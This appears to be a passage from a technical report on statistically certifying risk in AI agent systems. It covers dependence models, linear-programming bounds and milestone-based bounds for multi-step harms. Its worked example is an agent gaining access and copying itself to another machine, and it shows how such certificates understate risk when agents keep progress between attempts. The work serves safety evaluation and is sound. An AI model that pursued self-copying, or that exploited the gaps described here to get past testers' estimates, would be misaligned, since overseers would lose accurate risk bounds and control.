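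A model of dependence can therefore match the rate at which every pair of agents fails together and still understate the risk that all agents fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard dependence model, fitted to the average rate at which pairs failed together, predicted 2.6%. The true rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only 17 problems, but its 95% interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction.

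More data can make a certificate based on a fitted model less reliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* demonstrates this with three simulated agents. Each succeeds in 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. A Gaussian copula, a model in which one hidden bell-shaped variable affects all the agents, fits these rates and implies that all three succeed in 39.2% of missions. But all three succeed in only 33.0% under another joint distribution with the same individual and pairwise rates.

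If the second distribution is the true one, running more missions only gives the tester a more precise estimate of the wrong value, 39.2%. The statistical margin shrinks as 1/√n over n missions, but the gap of 6.2 percentage points between that value and the truth stays the same, so eventually the whole confidence interval lies above the truth. In 200 simulations at each sample size, the nominal 95% lower limit held 36% of the time with 250 missions and 1% of the time with 2,000, compared with 94% to 96% when the Gaussian model was correct. The single and pairwise rates are identical in the two cases, so the tester could not use them to tell which case applied.

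### A bound from measured joint outcomes

The Fréchet bounds avoid this error but are often too weak to use. If four agents each succeed in 75% of missions, they may never all succeed in the same one, so the guaranteed rate of joint success is zero. Measured joint outcomes narrow the range. In the example with three agents, the first agent succeeds in 60% of missions, the first and second both succeed in 46.5%, and the first and third both succeed in 46.5%. Both of these sets of missions fall within the first agent's 60%, so they must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of missions, where all three agents succeed.

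*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses linear programming to do this for any small group of agents:

1. List every pattern of success and failure. Four agents have 16 patterns, each with an unknown probability.
2. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for every measured rate, such as how often agents 1 and 3 both succeed, and divide the total error probability of 5% among the intervals.
3. Among all sets of pattern probabilities that satisfy the intervals, find the one in which all four agents succeed together least often. This minimum is the certified floor.

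If every interval contains its true value, the true probabilities are among the candidates, so the true success rate cannot be below the floor. This is true however the agents depend on each other.

The researchers applied the method to 717 missions, each run with four copies of one model. All four copies succeeded in 53.3% of missions. Using the success rates of each copy and each pair, the method certified a lower bound of 24.55% on the probability that all four succeed. Adding the rates for each group of three raised the bound to 41.16%. If these fourteen rates were known exactly, they would restrict the joint success rate to between 52.7% and 53.4%, so most of the remaining gap comes from having only 717 missions.

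When all the agents have run on the same missions, as they did here, the tester can count the missions in which all four succeeded. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit from that count is about 50%, well above the floor from linear programming. Linear programming is more useful when the tester has run the agents in smaller groups but never all together. It becomes impractical for large systems because each added agent doubles the number of patterns.

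The method allows the agents within a mission to depend on each other but still assumes that missions are i.i.d. The researchers checked for correlation between successive missions and found a design effect of at most 1.15. Assuming a design effect of 1.5 would lower the floor from 0.4116 to 0.3847. But all the missions ran within about four hours on one day, and the check cannot detect a condition that affected all of them equally.

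*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on probability that holds under any correlation among events within a single run. In the paper's example, the probability of a data leak is at most 30.0%, compared with 27.2% if the events are independent.

### Harm that takes several successes

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps, such as obtaining access, copying itself to another machine and starting to run there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide such a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. A tester sets up the starting situation for each milestone and gives the agent several attempts to pass it. Success is the dangerous outcome, so the tester hopes every attempt fails.

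In deployment the agent may make many attempts, and the risk depends on how much progress each failed attempt erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it has to pass all the milestones in a row. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. Saving progress at only some milestones falls between these two cases.

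The agent is much more likely to complete the task under full retention than under full reset. Suppose there are four milestones, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1%. In 100 attempts, the probability of completing the task is about one in a million under full reset. Under full retention, the agent needs only at least four successes among the 100 attempts, and the probability is 1.8%.

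The bound for a general agent comes from counting the possible ways to finish. Let p_1 to p_4 now be the maximum probabilities that an attempt at each milestone succeeds, and let B be the number of attempts.

1. Under full reset, the agent finishes with four successes in a row. The last of these can come at any attempt from the fourth to the Bth, so there are B − 3 possible positions.
2. The probability of success at all four attempts in a given position is at most p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4.
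3. By the union bound, the probability of finishing is at most (B − 3) × p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4.

Under full retention, the four successes can occur on any four of the B attempts. The tester therefore replaces B − 3 with the number of ways to choose 4 attempts from B, which is 3,921,225 when B is 100.

### Forty failed attempts as evidence

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the bound to results from *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. The aim is to find how many attempts in deployment can be allowed, given these failures, if the chance of completing the task must stay at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

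Forty failures have a probability of at least 2.5% only if the four success probabilities are small enough. Under this condition, their product is largest when each is 8.8%, which makes it about 1 in 16,600. Under full reset, the bound then stays below 1% as long as B − 3 is at most 166, so the record covers 169 attempts.

| What a failed attempt erases | Attempts covered by the counting bound | Attempts covered by a more exact calculation |
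|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 | 185 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | 20 | not calculated |
| Only the attempt itself | 9 | 10 |

The same forty failures thus cover 169 attempts under full reset but only 10 under full retention. If the tester assumes full reset but the agent keeps its progress, the certificate can be completely wrong. An agent with success probabilities of 8.8% would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Testers should therefore check what survives a failure, because an agent may have saved a password or a working script in its notes even if its environment resets.

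The amount of testing needed also grows with the number of deployment attempts at very different rates under full reset and full retention. To limit the risk to 0.01% over a million attempts, at the same confidence and with four milestones, the tester needs about 1,200 failed test attempts under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. Under full reset, the finishing probability depends on the fourth power of the success probability, so a modest reduction in that probability offsets a very large increase in the number of attempts.

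### Why the cap must hold after every history

The bound multiplies the four probabilities without assuming independence. It requires only that, after any history, the next attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability at most p_i. The proof follows one possible sequence of successes in time order. The first success has probability at most p_1, the second at most p_2 given everything before it, and so on. The agent may learn, change its strategy or stop early, provided that its probability of success at each milestone i never exceeds p_i.

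A cap on average success probabilities does not support this argument. Suppose the agent has access to an administrator's password in 8.8% of deployments, and every attempt succeeds with the password and fails without it. If each test attempt starts in a newly drawn setting, the agent passes each milestone with probability 8.8%, and all forty attempts fail with probability 2.5%. But in deployment, all attempts share one setting, so the agent completes the task in its first four attempts with probability 8.8%, above the certified limit of 1%. Once the agent has passed the first milestone, its next attempt is certain to succeed, so the cap does not hold conditional on earlier attempts.

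If the tester knows only the average success probabilities, the best upper bound on the probability of passing all four milestones in a row is the Fréchet bound, which is the smallest of the four averages. Forty clean milestone tests, ten at each, then limit this probability to 8.8%, the same limit as forty clean attempts at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo, that testing a safety system's redundant components separately gives no advantage over testing the whole system if the components' failures may depend on each other in any way.

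The whole reduction in testing therefore comes from the cap after every history. Without milestones, a tester would need 368 complete campaigns of 169 attempts each, all ending without completion, to support the same 1% claim at 97.5% confidence, whereas forty single attempts are enough with the cap.

### The transport assumption

The p_i in the bound must hold in deployment, but the tester measures them from prepared states. The bound therefore relies on the transport assumption that, after every history, the probabilities in deployment are no higher than the measured ones. It also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. The test checks neither this assumption nor the transport assumption.

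Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues name three ways the transport assumption can fail. The prepared states may differ from those the agent reaches on its own, attempts may share a hidden cause, or the agent may improve from one attempt to the next. In the first case, an agent that has reached the third milestone on its own may know things about the system that a prepared copy does not. They cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

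A tester can detect some of these problems by letting the agent work through the first milestones and then comparing its success rate at the next one with its rate from a prepared state. But if the agent rarely passes the first milestone, which is why the tester prepared those states, the tester will have little data for the comparison at later milestones.

For the protected file, small differences in how users word their requests could push the failure probability above the cap. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to produce 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that rewriting could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another.

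The union bound requires a cap only on the average failure probability over the queries users send, not on each query's. But a small test may miss the queries that contribute most to that average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how the highest failure probability among the queries grows with their number. In 100 queries, the highest is roughly the 99th percentile of failure probabilities, and in 10,000 it is roughly the 99.99th. If one query in 10,000 always causes a deletion and all others are safe, a test of 299 random queries has a 97% chance of missing it, while a deployment with 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including it.

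Longer test episodes, like the simulated months of work discussed earlier, also allow a weaker transport assumption. If 299 independent simulated deployments of 1,000 episodes each produce no deletions, the chance of any deletion in such a deployment is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. This takes 299,000 episodes, about as many as certifying each episode separately and then applying the union bound. But the tester no longer has to assume that a freshly reset agent is at least as risky as one with a long history. The tester only has to assume that the simulated users, tasks and environment match the real ones.
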